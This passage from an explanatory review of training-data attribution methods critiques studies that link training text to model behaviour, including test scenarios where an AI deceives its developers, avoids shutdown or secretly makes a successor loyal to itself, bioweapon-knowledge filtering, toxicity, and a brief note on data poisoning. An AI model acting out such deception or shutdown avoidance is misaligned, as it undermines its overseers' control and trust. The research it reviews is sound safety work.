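where $\phi''$ is the curvature of the loss on that example and $H$ here is the curvature of the total training loss, including the penalty on large parameters. The divisor is close to 1 if many other examples constrain the same parameters, and close to 0 if few do. Suppose two groups have a standard estimate of 2, with divisors of 0.9 and 0.2. Their Newton estimates are about 2.2 and 10. A dataset that is the only source of some kind of information is thus the most likely to be underestimated, though it may be the one a developer would most regret deleting.

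The predicted ranking was still fairly accurate for natural groups of unequal size. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects on test loss was 1 for the automatic labelling rules and between 0.77 and 0.86 for the crowdworkers, depending on the genre of the text. As before, the models were small and had converged.

### Adding second-order terms

Basu and colleagues correct the predicted shift in the parameters by dividing by $1-w$ and adding a term that compares the curvature of the group's loss with that of the whole training set. The term is zero if the two curvatures are the same, as in the one-parameter example, and its weight grows with the group's share of the training set.

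The correction was tested on logistic regression with handwritten digits by removing between 1.6 and 60 percent of the examples and retraining. For random groups, it almost always raised the correlation between the estimated and real effects by more than 40 percent once the group exceeded 36 percent of the data. For groups from a single class, it raised the correlation by at least 15 percent at every size. But in a neural network with two hidden layers, both the standard and corrected estimates were too small and had no significant correlation with the real effects.

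Heo and colleagues correct the response of the target measure instead. Let $u_Z = H^{-1}\sum_{z \in Z}\nabla L(z,\theta)$, so that the predicted shift is $u_Z/N$, and let $H_f$ describe how the target measure curves. Their estimate is

$$\hat I(Z) = \frac{1}{N}\,\nabla f(\theta)^{\top} u_Z + \frac{1}{2N^2}\,u_Z^{\top} H_f\, u_Z$$

The second part is the interaction term, which is left out when separate scores are added up. It is a sum over all pairs of examples in the group, including each example paired with itself. A pair usually adds a positive amount if the two examples push the parameters in directions that affect the target similarly, and a negative amount if they push in opposing directions. For a group of near-duplicates, the first part grows in proportion to the number of examples, and the interaction term grows with the square of that number.

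In the one-parameter example, the interaction term is $21^2/200 \approx 2.2$, which raises the estimate from 14.7 to 16.9. The term cannot correct the shift, so it accounts for only part of the effect of removing similar examples together.

The researchers compared the estimates with retraining on six pairs of datasets and models:

| Data | Model |
|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Logistic regression |
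| MNIST | Small neural network |
| FashionMNIST (pictures of clothes) | Small neural network |
| Concrete (strength of concrete) | Small neural network |
| Parkinsons (severity of symptoms) | Small neural network |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | ResNet-9, a small image network |

For each pair, they formed 50 groups, each containing a random example and the examples for which the model gave the most similar outputs. Each group had 400 examples, or 100 for the smaller Concrete dataset. They then retrained the model from scratch without each group in turn. The standard estimate ranked the groups well on some pairs and very poorly on others. The interaction term improved the rank correlation on every pair, by as much as 0.67. Also including Basu and colleagues' correction either made little difference or lowered the correlation substantially, even though the two corrections work perfectly together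 in our one-parameter example. Heo and colleagues attribute this to the fact that a neural network's parameters may not change smoothly as examples are reweighted.

These results don't show how well the method compares datasets of different sizes, because every group within a pair had the same number of examples. Retraining was slightly shorter than the original training, but by the same amount for every group in a pair. None of the six models was a language model.

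Heo and colleagues used the interaction term to choose fine-tuning data for Llama-3.1-8B, adding one example at a time and lowering the scores of examples similar to those already chosen. They selected 5 percent of about 270,000 examples for each of seven tasks. The average score was 66.9 with the interaction term, 63.0 with random examples and 57.3 with the examples that had the highest standard scores. On school maths problems, accuracy was 19.4 percent with the examples that had the highest standard scores and 46.8 percent with random examples. The experiment tests which examples are useful together and does not check the predicted effect of removing a dataset, but it shows that adding up separate scores can give very poor results.

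### Training backwards

Isonuma and Titov avoid the Hessian by changing the finished model directly. Their method, UnTrac, borrows from machine unlearning, the study of how to make a model forget some of its training data:

1. Measure the target loss of the finished model.
2. Take a batch from dataset Z and move the parameters in the direction that *raises* the loss on it, which is called gradient ascent.
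3. Repeat this with further batches from Z.
4. Measure the target loss again. The increase is the estimated influence of Z.
5. Return to the finished model and repeat the process for the next dataset.

If $\theta_0$ is the finished model, $z_i$ the batch at step $i$ and $\eta$ the learning rate, the procedure is

$$\theta_i = \theta_{i-1} + \eta\,\nabla L(z_i, \theta_{i-1}), \qquad \hat I(Z) = f(\theta_T) - f(\theta_0)$$

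with $T$ unlearning steps. In practice they use Adam, a common training algorithm that adjusts the step size for each parameter. If the parameters that help the model predict Pile-CC also help it predict toxic statements, damaging the first ability damages the second, and Pile-CC gets a positive score.

Gradient ascent does not recreate a model that never saw Z. Such a model would still predict text from Z reasonably well because of what it learned from other data, but gradient ascent can raise the loss on Z far above that model's loss. The score therefore depends on the learning rate and the number of steps, and we can only compare scores with one another. If every dataset gets the same number of steps, the procedure also doesn't account for each dataset's share of the training data, although a larger share magnifies the influence that fixed-budget retraining measures.

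UnTrac needs a separate run for each training dataset. A second method, UnTrac-Inv, needs only one run for any number of datasets because it unlearns the *test* text instead. It then measures how much the loss rises on each training dataset and gives higher scores to datasets with larger rises.

The two methods agree for a single small step. Let $g_Z$ be the gradient of the loss on Z and $g_{\text{test}}$ the gradient on the test text, each computed from all the examples at once. Unlearning Z moves the parameters by $\eta g_Z$, which changes the test loss by about $\eta\,g_{\text{test}} \cdot g_Z$. Unlearning the test text moves them by $\eta g_{\text{test}}$, which changes the loss on Z by about the same amount. After several steps, the two runs have different parameters and gradients, so their results differ more. Isonuma and Titov therefore use only 5 steps for UnTrac-Inv, with 256 test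 examples in each. The score improved over the first few steps and then got worse.

A single step also connects UnTrac to older methods. With ordinary gradient ascent, it gives the product of the two gradients, a method called GradDot. If the step includes the inverse Hessian, it gives the group influence function. *TracIn* adds up the product of gradients over the course of training:

$$\text{TracIn}(Z) = \sum_{t} \eta_t\, \sum_{z \in Z} \nabla L(z, \theta_t) \cdot g_{\text{test}}(\theta_t)$$

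where $t$ runs over saved checkpoints. When an ordinary training step on Z lowers the loss on Z, the product estimates how much the same step lowers the test loss. Like the group influence function, TracIn grows with the number of examples if we add them up.

### The test on eight datasets

Isonuma and Titov tested these methods on the 125-million-parameter model from the earlier sections and compared the estimates with the results of fixed-budget retraining for 40,000 steps. For each estimate they drew 10,000 examples from the dataset, whatever its full size. UnTrac processed these one at a time, which took about four hours per dataset on one graphics processor. Unlearning all eight datasets required 80,000 sequences, compared with 2.56 million for retraining eight models. UnTrac-Inv took about 30 minutes per test set, plus the time to measure the losses.

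The next table gives the correlation between estimated and actual influence, where 1 means perfect agreement. The "equal" mixture has 40,000 examples per dataset, and the "unequal" mixture has six times as many examples from Pile-CC as from Wikipedia. WinoBias contains sentences that pair occupations with gendered pronouns. The influence functions use the more stable of the two approximations to the inverse Hessian that the researchers tried.

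| Method | ToxiGen, equal | ToxiGen, unequal | WinoBias, equal | WinoBias, unequal | TruthfulQA, equal | TruthfulQA, unequal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDot | −0.123 | −0.250 | 0.418 | 0.446 | 0.156 | −0.524 |
| Influence functions | −0.068 | −0.343 | 0.559 | 0.584 | 0.250 | −0.362 |
| TracIn | 0.207 | −0.187 | 0.082 | 0.183 | 0.591 | 0.081 |
| UnTrac | 0.419 | 0.403 | 0.743 | 0.518 | 0.314 | 0.246 |
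| UnTrac-Inv | 0.372 | 0.393 | 0.813 | 0.275 | 0.582 | 0.360 |

UnTrac and UnTrac-Inv are the only methods in the table with positive correlations in all six columns. TracIn's correlation is negative only on ToxiGen with unequal datasets, where it fell from 0.207 to −0.187 while UnTrac's hardly changed. This supports the claim that unlearning handles unequal datasets better, at least for toxic text.

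The other two test sets support it less well. On WinoBias, unequal sizes lowered UnTrac-Inv's score from 0.813 to 0.275 and UnTrac's from 0.743 to 0.518, and influence functions did better than either. When Isonuma and Titov compared only the ranking of the datasets, UnTrac's score fell further, from 0.814 to 0.265. UnTrac therefore ranked the datasets by their effect on gender bias fairly well when they were equal in size, but poorly when they were not.

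Using equal-sized samples may explain some of the decline. A sample of 10,000 examples includes 62.5 percent of Wikipedia in the unequal mixture but only about 10 percent of Pile-CC. Summing scores over equal-sized samples gives the same ranking as averaging them, so TracIn no longer depends on dataset size, while fixed-budget retraining still reflects each dataset's share. Multiplying the estimates by $w/(1-w)$ would test this explanation with little computation. Equal sampling can't explain all of the decline, because the same mismatch affects UnTrac, which held steady on ToxiGen.

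The correlations are also uncertain because there are only eight datasets. With eight points, a correlation must exceed about 0.71 to be significant at the 5 percent level. If 0.419 were a single correlation, its 95 percent interval would run from about −0.41 to 0.87. Isonuma and Titov acknowledge the problem and average the correlations over parts of each test set, 13 parts for ToxiGen. This reduces the noise from individual test sentences, but all the parts still use the same eight training datasets. The small variation they report between runs, 0.063 for UnTrac on ToxiGen, comes from drawing different samples of 10,000 examples, so it is weak evidence of whether the method would work on other datasets.

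The ToxiGen results are probably too favourable as well, since the researchers chose the learning rate and other settings using ToxiGen. Those choices mattered a great deal. With plain gradient ascent instead of Adam, UnTrac's correlation was slightly negative (−0.147). Choosing good settings for a new kind of model may therefore require some of the retraining that the method is meant to avoid.

The earlier fine-tuning experiment on four synthetic tasks tested whether a shared answer format could make an irrelevant task look important. This could happen because unlearning a task whose answers are numbers might stop the model from giving numbers at all. UnTrac ranked the two relevant tasks highest in both versions of the experiment. But it scored the irrelevant task with the same answer format above the one with a different format, −0.57 against −1.21 in one version and −0.41 against −1.25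 in the other, while retraining put the two within 0.2 of each other in both. Unlearning thus seems somewhat sensitive to format, though not enough to make an irrelevant task look relevant.

### Averaging separately trained models

A developer can also train a small model on each part of the data and combine the models. In *Scalable Data Ablation Approximations for Language Models through Modular Training and Merging*, Na, Magnusson and colleagues (2024) start with one partly trained model and divide the remaining data into blocks of roughly equal size. They train a separate copy on each block. To predict how a model would perform after training on two blocks together, they average the parameters of the two copies and measure the perplexity of the result.

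The common starting point makes this possible. If training on one block moves the parameters from $\theta_s$ by $d_1$ and training on another moves them by $d_2$, the average is

$$\theta_s + \tfrac{1}{2}(d_1 + d_2)$$

Training on both blocks together would take twice as many steps, so the parameters would probably move further, but in a similar direction if neither block greatly changes what the model learns from the other. The averaged models only have to rank the mixtures in the same order as the jointly trained models, even if their perplexities differ.

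Na and colleagues started with a model of 130 million parameters that had already trained on 42 billion tokens of books and Wikipedia. They divided a collection of academic papers into 128 blocks by field and year, and trained a separate copy of the model on each block for a billion tokens. For 50 random pairs of blocks, they averaged the two copies and compared the result with a model trained jointly on both blocks. The perplexities of the averaged and jointly trained models on nine outside sets of text had a correlation of 0.961. For 50 triples, the correlation was 0.951. The jointly trained models all used 2 billion tokens for pairs and 3 billion for triples.

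Whole fields differ in size, so the researchers had to decide how to weight them. They could train one model on each field and average those, average the blocks within each field first and then give each field equal weight, or give every block equal weight. The correlations with joint training were:

| Mixtures | One model per field | Equal weight per field | Equal weight per block |
|---|---|---|---|
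| 14 pairs of academic fields | 0.790 | 0.984 | 0.848 |
| 15 pairs of an academic field and a Wikipedia topic | 0.963 | 0.807 | 0.989 |

The best weighting was very accurate in both cases, but it differed between them. In the second experiment, the Wikipedia topic always had one block and the academic field often had many. A developer with a new collection would need a few joint runs to find out which weighting works.

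The jointly trained models for whole fields used a billion tokens per block, so they trained longer on pairs with more text. Only the tests with equal blocks held the training budget fixed. The high correlations for whole fields therefore show that averaging can predict the combined effect of size and content.

The method saves compute by using each small model many times. Training on all 128 academic blocks takes about 640 GPU-hours, at five hours per block, and covers all 231 pairs of the 22 fields. Na and colleagues report that joint training on all those pairs would take 2,688 GPU-hours, but this number appears to be billions of tokens, because each of the 128 one-billion-token blocks belongs to 21 pairs. At five hours per billion tokens, joint training would take 13,440 GPU-hours, so the method saves about 95 percent instead of 76 percent. Neither figure includes the 42 billion tokens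 of shared training at the start.

The small averaged models' results also predicted those of jointly trained models with 1.1 billion parameters. The correlation across the 14 pairs of fields was 0.926, compared with 0.907 for small models trained jointly. This suggests that averaging loses little of the information that a small trial would provide.

Na and colleagues compared mixtures with the same number of parts, and did not check whether averages of different numbers of models are comparable. Their evidence therefore supports estimating the effect of replacing one dataset with another more directly than the effect of removing one without a replacement. They also trained the separate copies on at most 27 billion tokens after the shared 42 billion, and copies that train separately for much longer may become too different to average well. The method cannot measure the influence of data the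 model saw before the copies split.

### Choosing a mixture during training

Researchers have since applied influence functions to much larger training runs. In *TiKMiX*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) measure the influence of each domain of training data, such as academic papers or books, at intervals during pretraining. They use the scores to set each domain's share of the training data for the next stage, so a domain that was useful early in training can get a smaller share later.

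Their score, Group Influence, differs from the group influence function only in convention. Its sign is reversed because it measures the effect of giving the domain more weight, and it leaves out the factor $1/N$. To calculate it, they add up the gradients of all the examples in a domain and then apply the inverse Hessian once to the total, which takes much less compute than applying it to each example separately.

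Wang and colleagues argue that adding up individual scores misses interactions between examples, but their formula misses them too, because multiplying a sum of gradients by a fixed matrix gives the same result as multiplying each gradient and then adding. Their method computes the standard score faster but lacks the interaction term that Heo and colleagues later added. The score also grows with the number of examples, unless the samples from each domain are the same size.

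The simpler version, TiKMiX-D, puts the scores in a table $S$ with a row for each validation task and a column for each domain. To predict a mixture's benefit for each task, it multiplies each domain's score by its share of the mixture and adds up the results, written $Sw$ for shares $w$. An optimiser then looks for shares that give a large total benefit, spread the benefit evenly over the tasks and keep the mixture diverse. It rejects any mixture with a lower predicted benefit on any task than the current mixture.

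This prediction is linear, so it can fail when a dataset's share changes a lot. In the earlier chess example, an optimiser that used only the nearly flat slope at a share of 30 percent might remove almost all the chess text. Measuring influence again at each stage could reveal the mistake, but only after some training on the poor mixture.

A second version, TiKMiX-M, allows for interactions between domains. It generates many mixtures near the one TiKMiX-D recommends, calculates an influence score for each, and trains a regression model to predict a mixture's score from its domain shares. It then searches for the mixture with the highest predicted score. Because the regression is trained on influence scores and not on the results of training on those mixtures, it cannot correct an error that affects all the scores.

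Wang and colleagues trained models on up to a trillion tokens. They report that TiKMiX-D outperformed RegMix, which sets the shares from small training runs, while using 20 percent of the computation. TiKMiX-M improved results by an average of 2 percent across nine benchmarks. This is good evidence that the recommended mixtures were useful at a far larger scale than in the unlearning and averaging experiments.

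These results are weaker evidence for the influence scores themselves. The optimiser also rewards diversity and balance between tasks, which could improve a mixture even if some domains had inaccurate scores. A developer could check the scores directly by continuing training from the same checkpoint several times, leaving out a different domain each time and using the remaining domains to keep the number of tokens the same. The resulting changes in loss would show whether the scores rank the domains correctly over that part of training.

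## What have controlled comparisons shown about harmful and misaligned behaviour?

A developer who wants to know where a harmful behaviour came from rarely has the resources for everything the earlier sections recommend, namely matched budgets, a random control and several seeds. A few recent studies followed some of these recommendations. They compared the behaviour of models of one to seven billion parameters trained with and without a particular kind of text. To interpret their results, we need to know what replaced any text they removed and whether all the models were trained for equally long.

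### Text about AI systems

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) asked whether models behave worse because their training data describe AI behaving badly. When a model is told in a prompt that it is an AI assistant, its answer may reflect everything in its training data about AI systems, including science fiction and safety researchers' warnings.

The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of *midtraining*, a later stage with longer and better documents. The baseline used this data unchanged. For the filtered model, they removed documents that matched a list of keywords about AI or about menacing non-human minds such as HAL 9000, which made up 9.30 percent of the pretraining data and 7.88 percent of the midtraining data. They replaced these with random documents from the text they had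 kept, so this model also trained on 550 billion tokens.

For two other models, they kept the natural text and added about 1 percent synthetic documents (5 billion tokens in pretraining and half a billion in midtraining). One set of documents described AI systems that choose misaligned actions, such as deceiving their developers or avoiding shutdown. The other set described AI systems that consider such actions but choose the aligned alternative.

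The test consisted of 4,174 short scenarios with two options each. In one, an AI designing its successor can give the successor the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the scenarios from published material on AI safety. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 scenarios, called the Article questions, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per question. The researchers wrote no documents for the other 1,503, called the Textbook questions. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices before any post-training.

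| Training data | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7 | 39.6 |
| AI text removed and replaced | 30.9 | 21.7 |
| Unfiltered, plus misaligned AI | 50.8 | 40.1 |
| Unfiltered, plus aligned AI | 9.2 | 5.9 |
| AI text removed, plus aligned AI | 4.2 | 4.0 |

A model that ignored the content of the options would choose the misaligned one half the time, so the baseline's 45 percent and the 51 percent are both close to chance. A model that always chose the first option would also score exactly 50 percent, because the researchers asked every question with the options in both orders.

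The unfiltered baseline had the strongest preference for one position, which may explain some, but probably not most, of why it scored higher than the filtered model. With most prompts, the base models chose the first option 40 to 60 percent of the time. If a fifth of the baseline's answers depended only on position and the rest matched the filtered model's 31 percent, the baseline would score about 35 percent.

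### How good is the comparison?

The filtered model was pretrained on 500 billion tokens from a dataset of 453.5 billion, so it made about 1.1 passes over its text. That is too little repetition to matter much, judging by the experiments on repeated data in an earlier section. The measured effect therefore comes mostly from replacing text about AI with average web text. The filter removed neutral discussion of AI as well as alarming stories, so we can't tell from the 14-point drop which removal was responsible.

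The models with synthetic documents trained for 1 percent longer than the baseline. Under the exponent assumed earlier for the effect of data on loss, this would lower the reducible loss by about 0.3 percent, so the extra training can't explain a drop of 36 points. A more serious problem is that nobody trained a model with the same amount of neutral synthetic text about AI. Documents written by language models in a dense, expository style might change the answers regardless of their content.

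The two models trained on synthetic documents are good controls for each other because they had the same natural text and the same amount of synthetic text. The synthetic documents covered the same situations but ended with opposite choices. The models differ by 42 points on the Article questions and by 34 on the Textbook questions. This is the best evidence in the study that descriptions of AI behaviour affect a model's choices.

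Each condition had one training run, which took about 20,000 GPU-hours. The published error bars, mostly 1 or 2 points, come from eight versions of the prompt, so they measure how much the result depends on the wording and order of the question but leave out seed noise. If seed noise on this test had a standard deviation of 2 points, as on some of the benchmarks discussed earlier, the difference between two single runs would have a standard error of 2.8 points. The rise from 45 to 51 percent, which disappears on the Textbook questions, would then be just over two standard errors, and the drop to 9 percent would be about thirteen. Nobody has measured the seed noise for this test, and it could be larger than 2 points.

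Some of the other runs partly make up for the missing seeds. Tice and colleagues added aligned documents to the training data of six models, with filtered or unfiltered data and at different stages of training. All six chose the misaligned option on less than 10 percent of Article questions. The runs aren't independent, because several continue from the same pretrained model, but chance is very unlikely to explain all six results.

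The last row of the table also shows that the effects of removing and adding documents overlap. Filtering lowered the rate on Article questions by 14 points without aligned documents and by 5 points with them. On Textbook questions, it lowered the rate by 18 points without them and by 2 points with them. The influence of natural text about AI therefore depends strongly on what else the model learns about AI, just as the influence of one copy of a forum depended on the other copy.

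Adding aligned documents changed the answers much more than filtering did, with about a ninth as much text, but the researchers had based that text on the test. The Textbook questions are a fairer check because no documents covered their situations, although these questions have the same writer and two-option format and concern similar risks. Other results suggest the effect is fairly narrow. Public-domain stories rewritten to include a kind and steadfast AI companion worked much less well. The aligned documents hardly changed the models' scores on the five main personality traits and did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrowly harmful examples starts to misbehave more generally.

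### The result after post-training

The researchers then gave every model the same post-training, which consisted of 2.15 million example conversations followed by preference optimisation on about 260,000 pairs of answers. They also trained versions with the synthetic documents added only late in training. For some, they spread half a billion tokens of these documents through midtraining. For others, they added the same half-billion in an extra stage at the very end, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary midtraining data. The table's post-training results use a prompt that tells the model to be helpful, honest and harmless.

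| Synthetic documents | Tokens (billions) | Article, before | Article, after | Textbook, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 44.7 | 33.5 | 31.3 |
| None, AI text removed | 0 | 30.9 | 27.7 | 23.1 |
| Aligned, throughout | 5.5 | 9.2 | 9.3 | 7.1 |
| Aligned, midtraining only | 0.5 | 6.0 | 13.8 | 13.3 |
| Aligned, at the end | 0.5 | 0.9 | 9.4 | 8.7 |
| Misaligned, throughout | 5.5 | 50.8 | 20.9 | 14.5 |
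| Misaligned, midtraining only | 0.5 | 67.2 | 42.3 | 38.0 |
| Misaligned, at the end | 0.5 | 73.5 | 42.6 | 38.1 |

The benefit of the aligned documents persisted. On Article questions, the model trained with them throughout chose the misaligned option 24 percentage points less often than the baseline. The benefit of filtering shrank from 14 points to 6 (4 to 10, depending on the prompt).

Misaligned documents added late in training pushed the models well past 50 percent, which guessing can't explain, and part of the harm remained after post-training. But the model that had ten times as many of them, spread over all of training, ended up less misaligned than the baseline. A developer would conclude that these documents do a little harm if they measured the influence before post-training, but that they help if they measured it afterwards.

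Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour makes that behaviour easier for post-training to suppress, an idea that other researchers had already tested with toxic text. This doesn't explain why the same model became markedly less misaligned near the start of midtraining, while it was still training on misaligned documents and before post-training had begun. Tice and colleagues have no explanation for this. The reversal could also be an accident, since there was only one run, so it seems too early to recommend adding misaligned documents.

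The post-training was also less thorough than what AI companies use. It included no reinforcement learning, and its safety examples were mostly about refusing harmful requests, whereas the test was about deception and power-seeking. More thorough post-training aimed at deception and power-seeking might leave smaller differences between the models. We also can't tell from choices in short scenarios how a model would act in a long task with tools, which models of this size could not carry out.

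### Removing dangerous knowledge

The unfiltered baseline came from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), an earlier project that used many of the same methods. The researchers wanted to train a model that had never learned facts relevant to biological weapons. They measured this with WMDP-Bio, a test of harmless biological knowledge related to those facts.

The stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178. These made up 8.42 percent of the pretraining documents and 9.36 percent of the annealing documents. The gentler filter ran a small classifier on those documents and kept many of them. All the models trained on 550 billion tokens, so those trained on filtered data made slightly more than one pass over it.

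The table shows accuracy on two versions of the test. In the multiple-choice version, the researchers dropped questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. In the other version, the model doesn't see the options, and the researchers check which answer it gives the highest probability. Guessing would score 25 percent on both. The last column averages four tests of general ability.

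| Pretraining filter | Annealing filter | Multiple choice | Options hidden | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Strict | Strict | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Strict | Gentle | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |
| Gentle | Gentle | 35.3 | 25.7 | 57.4 |
| Gentle | Strict | 36.8 | 25.2 | 56.2 |

Filtering brought the models down to about the level of guessing when the options were hidden, but with the options visible they kept around half of the baseline's advantage over guessing, perhaps because some questions still give clues to their answers. The researchers trained one model for each combination of filters, but the four filtered models' scores differed by less than 3 points on either version of the test. The smallest drop from the baseline was 6 points on one version and nearly 10 on the other. The small gains in general ability are less convincing because they come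 mostly from one reading test.

The choice of replacement text also made little difference to how much dangerous knowledge the models lost. The second row of filtered models above had a strict filter in pretraining and a gentle one in annealing. For these models, the researchers replaced the removed annealing documents with scientific ones that the classifier had approved, which kept the amount of science roughly constant. The models still lost about as much dangerous knowledge as those filtered strictly throughout, so the loss seems to come from the absence of particular documents rather than a general shortage of biology. A model can't work out many of these facts from other text, so average web pages and harmless science papers are equally poor substitutes.

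O'Brien and colleagues tested models from a study by Maini and colleagues and found that those trained on data filtered for toxic text did not consistently resist attempts to train harmful behaviour back in. They suggest that filtering works for knowledge because it comes from a small set of documents, but may not work for propensities, such as being rude or going along with harmful requests, because these require no precise information.

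The results on text about AI only partly fit this distinction. Choosing a misaligned action is a propensity, and filtering did reduce it. But adding good examples reduced it much further, whereas O'Brien and colleagues found no comparable way to make a model forget. Adding documents with deliberately false biology gave no better results than filtering alone. The distinction is plausible, but it rests on comparisons between studies with different filters, tests and models.

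### Toxic text

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre et al., 2023) was an early attempt to measure what models lose when toxic text is filtered out of their training data. According to *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, it found that filtering made models worse at recognising toxicity and at answering questions in most subject areas. The result concerns models straight out of pretraining, whereas most people now use models that have had extensive post-training.

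The later study looked at both stages and found that more 4chan text made base models more toxic but steered models less toxic. The researchers trained one-billion-parameter models and kept the amount of clean text fixed. They raised the share of 4chan text from zero to 25 percent in steps of five percentage points, with two seeds at each step.

The researchers added 4chan text without removing any clean text, so the total grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens, and the model with the most toxic mixture was trained for about 28 percent longer than the clean one. This ensured that no harm could come from losing clean text, but it does not separate the effect of the 4chan text from the effect of more training. The right control would be a model trained with the same amount of extra clean text.

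The missing control probably matters little for the 10 percent mixture, because it needed only about a tenth more training. The next table compares this mixture with the clean model. The first two columns of results give the toxicity of the models' responses to two sets of prompts, on a scale from 0 to 100. The earlier ToxiGen experiments instead measured the probability of fixed toxic statements. The last column gives the loss on ordinary web text, which shows how much each treatment damaged the model.

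| Treatment | 4chan share | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| None | 10% | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 0% | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Weak steering | 10% | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 0% | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| Preference optimisation | 0% | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
| Preference optimisation | 10% | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |
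| Supervised fine-tuning | 0% | 39.3 | 28.0 | 2.68 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 10% | 37.6 | 25.8 | 2.71 |

*Steering* here means shifting the activations of 30 of the model's attention heads away from a direction associated with toxicity while it generates text. The model trained on some 4chan text was less toxic under weak steering than the clean model was under medium steering, and it also had lower loss, so its advantage doesn't come only from stronger steering. The benefit was similar with preference optimisation. With supervised fine-tuning, it was only about 2 points, and two seeds are too few to confirm a difference that small with much confidence.

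The researchers suggest this happens because a model trained on hardly any toxic text has no clear internal representation of toxicity, so steering against it disturbs unrelated things. As evidence, simple classifiers recognised toxic text from a model's activations more accurately if the model had trained on 4chan text. The difference was only about one percentage point on average, but steering depends on the few attention heads where recognition works best, and the model trained with 4chan text had more of those.

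With steering, the benefit of 4chan text was greatest at 10 percent and then declined, although the steered models were still less toxic than the clean one at 25 percent. Comparing only 0 and 25 percent would not have shown this peak. The best share would probably differ for a larger model or one with more thorough post-training.

### Removing preference pairs

Post-training datasets are much smaller, so researchers can retrain models more often. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) studied a fault in the open model OLMo 2 7B. The model usually refused harmful requests, but sometimes complied if the user added a harmless instruction such as a word limit. The fault appeared during preference optimisation on 378,341 pairs of answers. In some pairs, the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused.

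To find the responsible pairs, the researchers took the model from before preference optimisation and gave it a harmful answer and a refusal for each of 150 prompts. They subtracted the average activations for one from those for the other, and averaged this difference over the prompts. Then they calculated the same kind of difference between the preferred and rejected answers in every training pair, and ranked the pairs by how closely the direction of their difference matched that of the 150-prompt average.

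They tested the ranking by removing the top-ranked pairs, or by swapping the preferred and rejected answers, and repeating the preference optimisation each time. The original model gave 12,000 answers, 100 to each of 120 prompts, and 7.6 percent were harmful. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers after each change.

| Pairs chosen by | Remove 3,000 | Remove 12,000 | Remove 30,000 | Swap 3,000 | Swap 12,000 | Swap 30,000 |
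|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 6.8 | 8.2 | 6.7 | 7.7 | 5.2 | 5.0 |
| Activations | 5.1 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 6.4 | 6.3 | 1.7 |
| Gradients | 3.8 | 3.1 | 5.8 | 6.7 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| A toxicity judge | 3.5 | 3.9 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 4.6 | 3.7 |

Unlike swapping, removal shrinks the dataset, here by up to 8 percent, and the paper describes no replacement pairs. But the paper also tests removing the same number of pairs at random, a control missing from the toxicity experiment of Coalson and colleagues. Random removal had no consistent effect, so the shorter training explains little of the improvement. With 30,000 pairs removed, the activation method gave 57 percent fewer harmful answers than random removal, compared with the reported 63 percent fewer than the original model.

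The control matters more for swapping. Swapping 30,000 random pairs lowered the rate from 7.6 to 5.0 percent, presumably because each swapped pair also cancels the effect of another pair and so weakens the preference optimisation as a whole. Accuracy on school maths problems fell from 72.5 to 68.5 percent, part of the way back to the 53.8 percent the model scored before preference optimisation. Swapping the top-ranked pairs reduced the rate by 67 percent relative to this control, compared with 78 percent relative to the original 7.6 percent.

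The random removals also give a rough idea of the noise between runs, which the published intervals leave out because they cover only the choice of prompts. If removing random pairs has no real effect, the results of 7.6, 6.8, 8.2 and 6.7 percent are four measurements of the same quantity, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. Noise of that size could easily explain the difference between 2.9 percent for the activation method and 3.6 percent for the toxicity judge, but not the drop from about 7 to 3 percent.

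Xiao and Aranguri also removed whole sources of data. Twenty language models had written the answers. For each ranking method, the researchers dropped every pair that involved any of the four models most over-represented among its top 3,000 pairs. We added up the preferred answers from those models.

| Ranking method | Preferred answers from the four models | Harmful answers afterwards |
|---|---|---|
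| Activations, best match with any of the 150 prompts | 92,622 | 1.2% |
| Activations, average direction | 99,004 | 2.3% |
| Toxicity judge | 32,099 | 3.0% |
| Gradients | 49,159 | 3.3% |

The first result is the lowest rate in the study, but the amount of data removed is again a confound. The two activation methods removed about two to three times as much data as the others, and the true numbers are higher still, because a pair was also removed if only its rejected answer came from one of the four models. Randomly removing 30,000 pairs had little effect, so the sources probably contributed to the fault. But the paper reports no random removal of matching size for this test, so we can't conclude that the activation methods are better at identifying bad sources.

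### Share or number of documents?

In all these experiments, the harmful or helpful text is measured by its share of the training data (1 percent of tokens, 10 percent of the mixture, 8 percent of pairs). The share and the absolute amount of that text rise and fall together if the total is fixed, or if researchers add toxic text to a constant amount of clean text. We therefore can't tell from these studies whether the effect depends on the share or the amount.

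To separate them, researchers have to vary the total as well. Three runs would be enough in principle, leaving seed noise aside:

| Run | All training tokens | Tokens of the text in question | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 billion | 50 million | 0.1% |
| B | 500 billion | 50 million | 0.01% |
| C | 500 billion | 500 million | 0.1% |

If only the number of documents matters, B should behave like A. If only their share matters, C should behave like A. The result could also fall somewhere in between.

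For data poisoning, there is evidence that the number of malicious documents matters more than their share of the dataset. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), by researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, reports that the number an attacker needs stays small and nearly constant as the training data grows.

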